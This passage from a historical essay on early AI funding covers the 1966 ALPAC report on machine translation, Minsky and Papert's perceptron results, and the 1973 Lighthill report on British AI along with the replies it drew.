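In 1964 the three agencies that paid for most of the research, the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, got the National Academy of Sciences to set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its chairman was John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had asked Minsky in 1961 how long he would have to wait. Some members had worked in the field themselves. Anthony Oettinger worked on translation at Harvard, which had received about $1.3 million for it, but he had already written that he agreed with the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique (Oettinger 1963). The committee was well qualified, and it probably leaned towards scepticism from the start.

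ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) compared ways of translating Russian scientific texts. The Air Force ran the main working system, in which people corrected the computer's output.

| Method | Cost per 1,000 Russian words | ALPAC's rating of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected machine output | $7.63 | Unsatisfactory |
| Joint Publications Research Service, which used part-time specialists | $21.60 | Fair |
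| Outside contractors | $33 | Fair to good |
| Machine output corrected by people | $36 | Fair |
| Air Force staff translators | $40 | Good |

Corrected machine translations took 109 days on average, and 44 days for urgent documents. The research service promised 50 pages in 15 days. The computer caused little of the delay, which came mostly from correcting the text and assembling the pages with their figures and equations.

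To measure quality, the psychologist John Carroll asked 18 Harvard students who knew no Russian to rate sentences from six translations on a nine-point scale of intelligibility. The three human translations averaged between 7.4 and 8.3, and the three machine translations between 4.7 and 5.7. A score of 5 meant that a reader could work out the general idea after considerable study. One sample from the Air Force's system contains the phrase "cages of different fabrics", where the Russian scientist meant cells of different tissues. (A special glossary for biology would have fixed that one.)

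Uncorrected output was cheap, so ALPAC calculated when it would be worth using. The saving S per 1,000 words is

S = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H)

where C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is the hourly cost of a reader's time, N is the number of readers, and T_M and T_H are the hours each reader needs for the machine and human versions. ALPAC put W at $10 and the reading times at 0.16 and 0.08 hours, which gives S = 13.97 − 0.80N. The machine therefore saved money with up to 17 readers and lost it with 18 or more. One agency printed 175 copies of most of its translations. ALPAC counted each copy as a reader, which favours human translation, and elsewhere in the same report the committee worried about translations that nobody reads.

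Some of ALPAC's other evidence was weaker than its conclusions. Seven editors ranked five translations from the research service above five from the Air Force, and ALPAC called the research service's translations superior. But the committee calculated that the difference could have been due to chance, and the Air Force sample that ranked last was an unedited draft by a human translator. In another test, 23 translators translated one document and corrected a machine translation of a second. They averaged just under nine words a minute at both tasks. Eleven were faster at correcting, but the four fastest translators were all slower at it, which suggests that machine drafts were of some use to slower translators.

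ALPAC also compared current output with sentences from the 1954 demonstration and found the older sentences more readable. Hutchins complains that this ignored how artificial the demonstration had been. His criticism seems a little harsh, since ALPAC described the 1954 text as "simple, or selected" and the early results as deceptively encouraging.

### What happened to the money

ALPAC found "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation, and no need for it either. The research service had about 4,000 translators under contract but used only about 300 in an average month. The committee still recommended supporting computational linguistics as a science, whether or not it led to better translations, and practical aids for human translators. A West German military agency already had a computer that printed a list of the technical terms in each text with their German equivalents.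 In the agency's trials, translators without the list needed 66% more time on average.

Reviewers at the Academy feared that agencies would read the report as a reason to cut everything. Pierce therefore added an estimate that computational linguistics deserved $2.5 to $3 million a year. This was more than the old programme's yearly average, since the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work in ten years.

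The reviewers had reason to worry, at least about translation. Haigh writes in *Communications of the ACM* that American funding for machine translation dried up after the report. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had projects, including the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. According to the translation company Pangeanic's blog, research did not stop at once, and a group at Wayne State University continued. Some of the funding was gone before the report came out. ALPAC's tables show that the CIA's last grant to Georgetown ran out in March 1963, and that Air Force support fell from $2 million in 1964 to less than $0.7 million in 1965. The report remained influential, and James Lighthill cited it against AI in 1973.

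Given the evidence in 1966, it was reasonable to stop paying for an automatic translation service. The systems cost more than the best human alternative and produced worse text, and after twelve years nobody knew how to fix the underlying problem. Cutting basic research was a separate decision, which ALPAC had advised against. The committee misjudged demand. It noted that requests for one set of government-funded translations were five times the supply, but dismissed this because "the demand for almost any free commodity is insatiable". Online translation services later grew by meeting this demand for free translation.

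### Translation learned from examples

In the late 1980s a group at IBM gave up writing grammar rules and turned to the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence f, their program looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

The first factor is the probability of e as a piece of English, which the program estimated from English text. The second is the probability that f would be the French version of e, which it estimated from a large number of paired sentences. If *maison* often appears in French sentences whose English counterparts contain "house", the estimated probability that one word translates the other rises. Google opened a statistical translation service in 2006 and in 2016 began to replace it with a neural network trained to translate whole sentences.

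Large language models now choose the right meaning of "pen" in Bar-Hillel's example. They learn much of what his encyclopedia would contain by training to predict words in enormous amounts of text, so nobody had to write it for them. Weaver was right that the surrounding words are usually enough to determine a word's meaning, but only for a reader who already knows a lot, as Bar-Hillel had said.

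Researchers in 1966 lacked data, computing power and a method, but data may have been the easiest to get. The Air Force paid $4.09 per 1,000 words to have Russian text typed into its system. At that rate, typing 100 million words of English, about as much as the IBM group later had, would have cost about $400,000, and the French text about as much again, which the research budget could have covered. But the computers of 1966 could hardly have done the calculations on so much text, and without suitable computers there was little reason to work out the method.

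### How a perceptron learns

In July 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the Navy, which was paying for Frank Rosenblatt's research on the perceptron, expected the machine eventually to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. The perceptron could only learn to sort simple patterns into classes.

In its simplest form, a perceptron takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero and "no" otherwise. Training changes the weights only after a mistake. If the perceptron outputs "no" for a picture that should get a "yes", the training procedure adds each input to its weight, which raises the total for that picture. After a wrong "yes", it subtracts each input from its weight.

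*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) sets out the 1962 proof that this procedure works whenever a solution exists. The list of weights can be pictured as an arrow that starts with length zero. Each correction moves it at least γ in the direction of a correct solution, where γ is the margin by which that solution separates the two classes. After T mistakes it has moved at least Tγ in that direction. But the arrow's length is at most R√T, where R is the length of the longest input. So Tγ cannot exceed R√T, and the number of mistakes is at most (R/γ)². If R is 10 and γ is 1, the perceptron makes no more than 100 mistakes before it gets every training example right.

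### Why one layer cannot compute exclusive-or

The guarantee applies only if some setting of the weights is correct, and for some simple tasks there is none. Exclusive-or should give "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With weights w₁ and w₂, the four cases require:

- Inputs 0 and 0, answer "no": b < 0
- Inputs 1 and 0, answer "yes": w₁ + b > 0
- Inputs 0 and 1, answer "yes": w₂ + b > 0
- Inputs 1 and 1, answer "no": w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

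Adding the two "yes" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the two "no" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. These contradict each other, so no amount of training can find weights that work. Plotted on a graph, the four cases are the corners of a square, with the two "yes" corners diagonally opposite each other, and no straight line separates them from the two "no" corners. A single layer can get at most three of the four cases right.

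A second layer solves the problem. One unit outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, another outputs 1 if both are, and a final unit outputs 1 when the first does and the second doesn't. Researchers in the 1960s knew this, but they had no method for finding the weights for such a network from examples.

### What Minsky and Papert proved and what they guessed

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) covered much more than exclusive-or. Rosenblatt's machines had a layer of fixed detectors between the camera and the adjustable weights, and a detector that takes in both inputs makes exclusive-or easy. Minsky and Papert therefore studied how much of the picture the detectors need to take in. They proved that computing parity, which is whether the number of black pixels is odd, requires at least one detector that takes input from every pixel. Exclusive-or is the case with two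 pixels. They also proved that no fixed limit on the number of pixels per detector is enough to compute connectedness, which is whether a figure is all in one piece, for pictures of every size. These results undercut the main attraction of the perceptron, which was that it seemed to judge the whole picture by weighing many small local observations.

Minsky and Papert's theorems are correct, but they concern networks with one layer of adjustable weights. Their intuitive judgement was that the extension to several layers was "sterile", and they called it an important research problem to explain or reject that judgement. Many later accounts presented the judgement as a proven result.

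In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, a 1991 thesis that draws on interviews with researchers, Olazaran says that the controversy over neural networks was settled against them in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. In a later article, Olazaran argues that the rise of symbolic AI produced the official account, in which Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* showed that progress was impossible and researchers therefore gave up. Symbolic AI had built up its own system for distributing money and authority. Neural network researchers could interpret the evidence in more than one way.

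The order of events also suggests that the book was not the only cause. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had failed to train networks with several adjustable layers and had moved on to filters for electronic signals. At the Stanford Research Institute, a team that had built neural networks was already working on Shakey, a robot that planned its actions with symbolic methods. Funding was also shifting toward symbolic methods. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, Haigh writes, and most of that money went to MIT and Stanford, while Rosenblatt depended on the Navy.

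Still, Minsky and Papert had influence before their book was published, because they had been making their criticisms for years and drafts had circulated. The book probably sped up a decline that had already begun, and neural networks lost their best-known advocate when Rosenblatt died in 1971. Papert, who admitted that he was not a neutral observer, compared the standard history to a fairy tale in which he had a part, in *One AI or Many?* on the Daily Papert site.

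### Deeper networks after 1986

Backpropagation, the missing method for training several layers, required a different kind of unit. Rosenblatt's units switched abruptly from "no" to "yes", so a tiny change to a weight usually had no effect on the answer and gave no indication of which way to adjust the weight. If a unit's output rises smoothly, every small change has a measurable effect on the error. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying calculation in 1970. In 1974, five years after *Perceptrons*, Paul Werbos proposed using it to train such networks, but hardly anyone did until 1986.

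There were still reasons to doubt that deep networks would work. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar cite a 1992 proof by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest that deciding whether any weights fit a set of examples is NP-complete, even for a network with only two units in the middle layer. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case. However, the proof concerns the worst case, and training large networks on ordinary data turned out to be much easier.

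A more practical difficulty was that the error signal tended to shrink as it passed back through the layers. At each layer, backpropagation multiplies the signal by the slope of the unit's response, which is at most 1/4 for the most common smooth curve. If the weights are around 1, ten layers can shrink the signal to (1/4)¹⁰, about a millionth of its original size, and the early layers barely learn. Researchers later reduced the problem by using units whose slope is 1 whenever they are active, and by choosing better starting weights.

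In 2012 a network with about 60 million weights, compared with 512 in Rosenblatt's Mark I, won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its builders had trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics cards made for video games. Neural networks mainly lacked a training method in 1969, and data and computing power after 1986.

A funder in 1969 had good reason not to fund larger single-layer perceptrons, since Minsky and Papert had proved that they could not do some important tasks. Giving up on deeper networks is harder to defend, because nobody had shown that they would fail, and a few small grants would have kept research on them going. ARPA continued to fund symbolic AI even though its own unsolved problem, the combinatorial explosion, was at least as serious.

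## The Lighthill report of 1973 and the replies to it

In July 1972 James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, finished a survey of AI for the Science Research Council (SRC), the main funder of university science in Britain. He concluded that the attempt to build generally intelligent machines had failed, and he doubted that AI was a single field. The SRC published the survey in April 1973 with replies from four other academics, and Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reproduces the whole exchange. Many histories blame Lighthill for the fall in British AI funding that followed. He also looked 25 years ahead, so readers can compare his expectations with what had happened by 1997.

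### Why the council asked a mathematician

By 1971 the SRC was receiving more and more applications for AI research. The two main groups, at Edinburgh and Sussex, wanted expensive American computers. Edinburgh had a British machine, the ICL 4130, and the British Library's catalogue of Donald Michie's papers lists a 1971 proposal for its successor. Michie wanted a PDP-10, which most American AI researchers used, mainly because it ran the programs and programming languages from the big American laboratories. A British group without one could neither test that software nor build on it. In 1972 he also asked the SRC to fund a six-year project to develop "an intelligent problem-solving system", according to the British Library.

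Brian Flowers, the SRC's chairman, asked Lighthill, an authority on fluid dynamics with no background in AI, to write the report. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and charged £491.40 for 39 days' work. He described the report as a "highly personal view" by a lay person.

Michie never accepted the Lighthill report as a proper basis for policy. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie (1990) points out that the SRC already had an official review from its own computing committee, which had picked out machine intelligence for more support. Flowers, the SRC's chairman, personally commissioned Lighthill, whose private opinion then displaced the official one. Michie contrasts this with the American review of machine translation, whose chairman and members knew the technical area. Michie had a great deal to lose, but Lighthill's introduction confirms that Flowers made the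 decision to commission the report.

The survey was also less independent than it looked. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's papers to show that the SRC gave him a preliminary steer. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, calls it quite a strong steer about what the SRC expected him to find, and connects it with worries about the cost of American computers. The steer is a good reason to distrust the survey as a neutral description of the field, but it matters less for Lighthill's arguments, which other people soon checked.

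### Michie's laboratory and Freddy

Michie, like Alan Turing, had worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, during the Second World War. In 1966 he became director of Edinburgh's new Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception. Two Cambridge academics joined him in 1967: Richard Gregory, a psychologist who studied vision, and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a professor of theoretical chemistry who had become interested in how the brain stores information. Longuet-Higgins regarded computers mainly as tools for studying the mind. One of his early projects was a typewriter with rudimentary predictive text.

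Gregory, who had been doing much of the department's administration, left for Bristol in 1970. The others then quarrelled over who should take on his duties and who could use the computer, until the university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group out of the department. Lighthill's proposal to separate the engineering side of AI from the study of the brain therefore resembled a split already under way at Edinburgh.

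The department's best-known project was Freddy, a robot with a television camera, a mechanical hand and a movable table. By 1973 Freddy could use the camera to separate and recognise the wooden parts in a heap, then assemble them by touch into a toy car. For a new assembly job, its operators needed an hour or two to show it the parts and a day or two to program the movements. The builders followed Gregory's maxim that the cheapest store of information about the real world is the real world itself. A robot that can look at the table again does not need a complete and constantly updated description of it.

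Michie recalls that Lighthill asked to see Freddy in 1972 but did not want anyone to run or explain it. In his 1973 reply, Michie had implied that Lighthill never asked to see the robotics work. Freddy's best results came after the visit. They would have been some evidence against Lighthill's view, because the same system could learn to recognise different sets of parts and so had some generality. But people still had to program each assembly in detail, which agreed with what he said about AI programs in general.

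### Three categories and a bridge

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories by its purpose. Category A, advanced automation, aims to replace people in particular jobs, such as reading typed characters or assembling products. Category C, computer-based study of the central nervous system, builds models of the brain and mind to compare with experiments. Category B, which he called both "bridge activity" and "building robots", lies between them. He used "robot" to mean a device that mimics human abilities but is not meant to do anything useful, so a chess program counted as a robot but a working arm in a car factory did not.

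Agar found a precedent for this scheme in Michie's 1964 survey for the SRC. Michie drew the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, nervous-system research at the other, and a bridge with a question mark between them. The two pictures are so alike that Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken his from Michie's, directly or indirectly.

Lighthill's argument went roughly as follows:

1. Automation and nervous-system research both have clear purposes, so engineers can judge one and biologists the other.
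2. They have little in common, since the best way to do a job by machine need not resemble the way a brain does it.
3. AI is therefore a single field only if the robot-building in the middle feeds useful results to both sides.
4. After 25 years, it has fed them very little.
5. The useful parts of AI belong with control engineering and with biology, and they will drift there.

Most of the survey is evidence for the fourth step, although Lighthill was also disappointed with automation, which he compared with what ordinary engineering had achieved in the same years. The British authorities had just accepted that a conventional automatic landing system for aircraft would fail less than once in ten million landings. AI researchers had found it surprisingly hard to make machines read even printed characters. Speech recognisers worked only with very small vocabularies, and Lighthill called the large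 sums spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted". He cited the ALPAC report as evidence that machine translation had failed.

Lighthill criticized robots with hands and eyes most. He wrote that programs used a great deal of computer time to tell apart everyday objects of very different shapes against a plain background, and that coordinating a hand with a camera had proved dauntingly difficult even at a level an octopus can learn. He also speculated, though he called the idea highly uncertain, that men build robots to compensate for being unable to give birth. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that a scientist's unconscious motives have no bearing on the value of the work.

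### Why general programs failed

Lighthill singled out the combinatorial explosion as one general cause of the disappointments. He applied it to stored knowledge, where ten facts can form 1,023 different groups of one or more, and thirty facts can form more than a billion. A program that has to discover for itself which facts belong together soon has too many groups to try. Theorem-proving programs had already met this problem. Logicians had described procedures that would eventually find a proof of any provable statement in a basic system of logic. In the 1950s researchers hoped to run these procedures on computers, but the number of steps grew so fast that better machines hardly helped.

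DENDRAL, one of the programs that worked, inferred a chemical's structure from the masses of the fragments it broke into. It succeeded because its builders had put in a lot of detailed chemistry to guide its search. Lighthill concluded from such cases that AI programs do well only when people supply a large amount of knowledge about one narrow subject. He thought this undermined the whole ambition of AI, because the intelligence in such a program comes from the people who wrote it.

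Lighthill chose chess as his test case because computer manufacturers wanted a spectacular win and had put considerable resources into chess programs. The best programs played like experienced amateurs in an English county club. They looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a weighted sum of many features. People had devised this formula, and the computer contributed speed and reliability.

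### SHRDLU

Lighthill added a postscript about SHRDLU because the program had restored some researchers' optimism. Terry Winograd had written it for his doctoral thesis at MIT. It held typed conversations in English about coloured blocks, pyramids and a box on a simulated table.

SHRDLU turned each sentence into a small program and then ran it. The command "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", for example, could mean that the pyramid is already on the block and should go into the box, or that it should go onto a block that is already in the box. SHRDLU could check its record of the table, and if no blue pyramid was on a block, it could rule out the first reading.

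To carry out a command, SHRDLU worked backwards from the goal. Its hand could pick up a block only if nothing was on top of it, so if a green block was on top of a red one, SHRDLU first had to find a free place for the green one. Winograd wrote this knowledge as procedures, each labelled with the kind of goal it could achieve, and the program called whichever procedure matched the current goal. When a procedure failed, the program undid its steps and tried another, which programmers call backtracking. It also kept a history of its goals and actions, so it could answer questions about why it had moved something. It queried commands that were impossible or ambiguous.

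Lighthill admired Winograd's thesis on SHRDLU and thought it would have a real influence on the psychology of language, but he warned against generalizing from one success. A large computer and very sophisticated programming had been barely enough for a slow conversation about a few blocks. SHRDLU resolved ambiguities by proving facts about the blocks on the table, and the combinatorial explosion would stop it from doing the same in a much larger world.

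Sutherland thought it particularly unfair to treat SHRDLU as an isolated success, because it drew on ten years of earlier work. Winograd had used existing programming languages and a grammar similar to one by William Woods. Sutherland was right about the history, but Lighthill's doubts about scale proved correct. Nobody managed to extend SHRDLU's methods to ordinary conversation, and by the 1980s Winograd himself was arguing against the approach.

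### Whether basic AI research has aims of its own

The most damaging replies challenged the third step of Lighthill's argument, which assumed that building robots was worthwhile only for what it contributed to the other two categories. Sutherland renamed the robot-building category, B, "basic research". He wrote that it aims to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour and what principles they share, whether or not they are used by brains or useful in factories. Lighthill gave no reason why this was not a legitimate science.

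Michie made the same point by comparing robots to wind tunnels. Engineers use wind tunnels to study both aircraft and bird flight, but the bridge between the two subjects is the science of aerodynamics, not "building wind tunnels". He saw robots, likewise, as equipment for testing a theory of intelligence. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), published in the February before the survey came out, had described AI's scientific goal as a systematic theory of intelligent processes wherever they occur. Michie admitted in his reply that this science was still primitive.

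John McCarthy reviewed the symposium for the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1974. His *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* objects that the three categories leave out what should be the field's main activity, the study of problem solving in itself. McCarthy argues that the structure of a problem does not depend much on who is solving it. Chess, for instance, seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors".

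This reply answers the argument as Lighthill stated it. If basic AI research has its own subject, it can be worth doing even if it produces nothing useful to engineers or biologists within the decade. But the reply does not show that the research had found much. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who broadly agreed with Lighthill, doubted that there were many general principles to find, but he conceded at least one, a theorem that Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael had published in 1968.

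The theorem is about finding the shortest route through a network, such as a road map. For each partial route, the program calculates

f = g + h

where g is the distance travelled so far and h is an estimate of the distance still to go. It always extends the partial route with the lowest f. Suppose one route has covered 30 miles and ends 50 miles from the destination in a straight line, while another has covered 20 miles and ends 90 miles away. Their totals are 80 and 110, so the program extends the first. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that if h is never larger than the true remaining distance, the first route to come up for extension that already ends at the destination is a shortest one. Any shorter route would still have an unfinished part with a lower total, and the program would have extended that first.

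The A* search method works equally well for roads, puzzles and a robot's movements, and its descendants are now common in route planners and video games. It came out of the work on Shakey, the sort of project Lighthill put in category B. Lighthill was still partly right, because although the procedure is general, somebody has to supply knowledge about each new kind of problem in the form of h, an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal.

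### The argument over side effects

Defenders of AI also pointed to its by-products. Michie listed programming tools that began in AI laboratories, including list processing, which lets a program store data without reserving a fixed amount of space. Sutherland thought that nearly all the useful ideas had come from basic research and then spread to automation and psychology. He pointed out that the only specific achievement Lighthill credited to category C, the idea of a short-lived visual store in the mind, had been borrowed from computing and confirmed by experiments that involved no programming.

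Needham rejected this defence. He wrote that backtracking was an old technique, and that AI researchers had more often packaged such ideas attractively than invented them. Sutherland had presented it as a recent insight that a program must start on a sentence's meaning before it finishes analysing the grammar. Needham had first met that idea sixteen years earlier, in work on language by computer, and it was not new even then. He thought the failed research on machine translation deserved more credit than either side gave it.

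McCarthy largely agreed with Needham about practical applications. AI's contribution there had been significant but "mostly peripheral" to its central problems, and others could have developed much of it without having AI in mind. He put more weight on psychology, where AI had encouraged researchers to propose detailed models of what goes on inside the mind. Longuet-Higgins thought this was AI's main justification. A theory of vision or language written as a program has to be complete, and its defects show as soon as somebody runs it.

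In his reply Longuet-Higgins proposed the name "cognitive science" for the sciences of thought and perception that AI might enrich. He agreed with Lighthill about robots and Michie's plans, but he also expressed sympathy for Sutherland's defence of basic research, and he thought Lighthill paid too much attention to the brain's hardware and too little to its software. Bushell, who places him firmly on Lighthill's side, is therefore only partly right.

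None of these replies made a strong case for what Michie wanted. Sutherland, the most thorough defender of basic AI, wrote that much of the British work was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories and that spending, say, £1 million on it immediately would not be profitable. He suggested sending young researchers to America, buying a PDP-10 and supporting a few able people for five to seven years. Michie objected to this view of British research and referred readers to a favourable assessment by Nilsson.

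### Replies about the explosion and about chess

Nobody denied that the combinatorial explosion was a problem. Sutherland and McCarthy both answered that AI researchers had known about it for years, and that a heuristic is by definition a way of reducing it. McCarthy admitted that some people had been briefly over-optimistic about general heuristics for proving theorems. Sutherland called it "almost an act of faith" to say in advance that no heuristics would ever manage a large body of knowledge.

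The replies also answered the complaint that people had to supply the knowledge. Finding a form in which a program can use what people know is a hard research problem, and McCarthy thought that programs would not learn much until somebody had solved it. That turned out to be wrong, or at least the problem did not have to be solved first, since large language models pick up such knowledge from text. Nobody in the exchange expected this, including Lighthill, who thought machine learning was feasible only for tiny vocabularies such as the ten digits.

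McCarthy's answer about aircraft has held up better. Lighthill had compared AI with engineering on the problem of automatic landing, but engineers had already removed the difficult part of that problem. An automatic landing system gets radio signals that give its exact position relative to a straight, empty runway. Landing on an unprepared dirt strip, which might have cows or potholes on it, would require AI, and so would driving a car in ordinary traffic.

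Lighthill had located a chess program's knowledge in the formula that grades positions. McCarthy corrected him, writing that experiments had shown programs usually lost because they had not looked at the right line of play. But McCarthy wrongly expected master-level chess to also require the ability to recognise patterns and "chess ideas". The program Belle reached master level in 1983, mainly by searching very fast, and Deep Blue combined enormous speed with a grading formula that people had tuned in great detail. Lighthill's account of what the human and the machine each contribute describes Deep Blue rather well, although he had offered it as a reason for discouragement.

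### The televised debate

In June 1973 the BBC filmed Lighthill debating the survey against Michie, Gregory and McCarthy at the Royal Institution in London. The programme's listing, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, describes him as very pessimistic about giving robots anything like human intelligence, even with the largest computers.

McCarthy's *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973) lists the points he meant to make. He thought it should be enough, to refute Lighthill, to show that there are real questions about intellectual mechanisms and that experiments can help answer them. He compared chess in AI to the fruit fly, which geneticists use because it is convenient, and planned to ask whether Lighthill would rather do genetics on elephants. He also wrote that it might be more fruitful to psychoanalyse the decision to have a hydrodynamicist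 judge AI than to psychoanalyse the people who build robots.

The BBC cut one exchange from its broadcast of the debate. In *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, McCarthy (1990) recalls pointing out that physicists had studied turbulence, the irregular motion of fluids, for a hundred years without fully understanding it. Turbulence was part of Lighthill's own field, so the comparison should have embarrassed him, but he replied that it was time to give up on turbulence too. McCarthy was "completely floored" and regretted the cut, because the exchange would have shown viewers how readily Lighthill gave up on a science. Other specialists kept studying turbulence and made considerable advances. This account relies on McCarthy's memory seventeen years later, and he misdated the debate by a year.

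### Why Lighthill wanted applications

The remark about turbulence fits Agar's explanation of the whole survey. Agar argues that Lighthill held throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to solving practical problems. Lighthill had run the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's centre for aviation research. For sixteen months in the early 1950s, he held back an important paper on the noise that moving air makes so that he could rewrite it for engine designers. He told other applied mathematicians that they had to connect rigorous reasoning, computation and physical argument with an application.

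To someone with this principle, a program that stacked imaginary blocks was suspect from the start, because it neither helped factories nor explained any observation of the brain. Agar's reading also explains why Lighthill approved of a £40 million Japanese programme to automate factory assembly. If Agar is right, Lighthill was applying a general rule about science, which he apparently also applied to his own field, more than he was judging AI's results.

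It may not be the whole explanation. Michie's department had some practical connections, including a company that sold software for its programming language, POP-2, and Agar wonders whether Lighthill knew about this or ignored it. Lighthill also had strong views on the people at Edinburgh. He wrote in 1982 that his report had helped AI there to flourish "while Michie moved to the sidelines". In a 1986 interview that Michie quotes, Lighthill described his task as "damping down the enthusiasm" for cooperation between biologists and computer scientists.

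### McCarthy's complaints about his own field

"Lighthill had his shot at AI and missed," McCarthy wrote, but he did not think this showed that all was well in the field. He complained that much AI research had the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which somebody gets a computer to do something no computer has done before and publishes a paper announcing it, often without a coherent account of how the program works. He gave the example of a newsletter that printed the scores of a computer chess tournament as if the programs were human players. McCarthy wanted to know why a program had missed the right move in a position, what class that position belonged to, and how a later program could recognise the class.

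McCarthy also complained that mathematicians were attracted to theories with good theorems, such as statistical decision theory, that had turned out to have little relevance to AI. Another complaint was that every so often somebody invented a general scheme that would supposedly solve any problem once a programmer had added the facts. He wrote that confidence in two of these schemes, Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver and the PLANNER language behind SHRDLU, had led to published predictions that computers would reach certain levels of performance by certain dates. The predictions might have come true if the schemes had been adequate, but the schemes were not. McCarthy asked the inventors of future schemes to be more guarded in stating their hopes.

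McCarthy diagnosed the failed forecasts better than Lighthill did. Lighthill treated them as evidence against the research, while McCarthy traced them to the assumption that a method that had worked on a few problems needed only more facts. Overall, McCarthy judged that AI had been "only moderately successful", progressing faster than most social sciences and more slowly than many physical ones.

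### Lighthill's forecasts for 1972 to 1997

Lighthill declined to forecast beyond the end of the century because he thought that period too uncertain to guide any decision. He attached no probabilities to his forecasts, and some are closer to judgements about the state of the art in 1972, but four are definite enough to score.

**No general self-organising system in the twentieth century.** Lighthill concluded that it was unrealistic to expect, before 2000, a system that could learn, organise a large body of knowledge and apply it over a wide field. He was right. In the 1990s, the largest machine-readable collections of common knowledge were typed in by people, and the programs that learned from examples each did one narrow job. Large language models, which come much closer to his description, arrived about twenty years after 2000. The opposing forecasts did badly. Respected scientists had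 written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. But his view was not especially bold, since nearly three quarters of the computer scientists in Michie's 1972 poll also expected human-level machines to take more than twenty years.

Lighthill's forecast that AI would split into separate fields was about half right. By 1997 researchers in vision, speech and robotics had their own conferences and often knew little of each other's work. Lighthill was satisfied, and his 1986 interview was titled "The development of AI has been very much as I forecast". Michie thought the forecast had turned out to be wrong. AI kept its name, its departments and its general conferences, and the split did not follow Lighthill's line between engineering and the study of the mind. Cognitive science, which had a journal by 1977 and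 a society by 1979, deliberately joined the two, as did the revival of neural networks in 1986. Of the researchers behind that revival, David Rumelhart was a psychologist, and Geoffrey Hinton had trained in psychology before taking a doctorate at Edinburgh under Longuet-Higgins.

Lighthill had predicted that the middle category would lose prestige and then money. What happened in Britain should count for little in judging that prediction, because his own survey helped bring it about. The United States is a better test, since his advice had no such influence there and research on general methods continued.

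Lighthill wrote that handwriting recognition "appears completely out of reach", without giving a date. That was a fair description in 1972, but within 25 years machines could read handwriting for the most valuable uses. In 1989 researchers at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from American postal codes, and by 1996 banks had begun to use a successor to read the amounts on cheques. Machines still read unrestricted handwriting poorly in 1997, and the Palm Pilot, a popular hand-held computer, required its owners to learn a simplified alphabet.

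Lighthill was also right that general robots would make no striking progress. In 1997 factories had hundreds of thousands of robot arms, but nearly all of them repeated programmed movements, and no robot could do a range of ordinary tasks in a place its programmers had not prepared. He had expected robots for practical jobs such as assembly to become part of engineering, and they did.

Lighthill's predictions were good on what would not arrive but weaker on where progress would come from. He expected a program's success to depend on how much detailed knowledge of its subject people built into it, and developers of expert systems tried this approach in the 1980s. He thought the money spent on speech recognition had been "wholly wasted", but by 1997 ordinary people could buy speech recognisers. These had improved mainly by estimating probabilities from large numbers of recordings and texts,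 with fairly little hand-written knowledge of language.

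## Whether the 1970s were an AI winter

Histories usually date the first AI winter from the Lighthill report and describe it as spreading from Britain to the United States. Some British research did lose its funding, though accounts differ on how much. American funders mostly kept paying but attached more conditions.

### British funding after 1973

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their widely used AI textbook that the British government relied on the Lighthill report when it ended support for AI in "all but two universities". Muehlhauser quotes this line, which does not name the two. Other popular accounts name three survivors, Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. Bushell gives no list and writes that funding for basic AI research in Britain "dried up quickly".

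These versions conflict less than they seem to. If the two survivors were Edinburgh and Sussex, which had the main AI groups, most of the field's researchers were at universities that kept some support. But the report also did the most damage at Edinburgh. Haigh even writes in Communications of the ACM that the SRC commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify cutting funding to Donald Michie's laboratory. The number of surviving universities is therefore a poor measure of the loss. The SRC's yearly spending on AI would be a better one, but none of these accounts includes it.

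In 1974 Edinburgh put most of its AI researchers into a new department and gave Michie a small separate unit. Christopher Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex the same year. Bushell thinks his failure to defend the old department had probably damaged his relations with Michie and hastened the move. Longuet-Higgins did not need the SRC for his salary, because he held a Royal Society research professorship from 1968 until 1988. Richard Gregory had set up his Bristol laboratory with money from the Medical Research Council. Researchers who studied the mind and brain could turn to funders other than the SRC, which was probably harder for those who wanted to build robots.

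AI research at Edinburgh continued. In 1977 David Warren and his colleagues produced a fast version of Prolog, a logic programming language, on a DEC-10, the type of computer Michie had wanted. So "dried up" may be fair for the large robotics projects Michie had planned, but it is too strong for British AI as a whole.

### The exchange of 1982 and the Alvey programme

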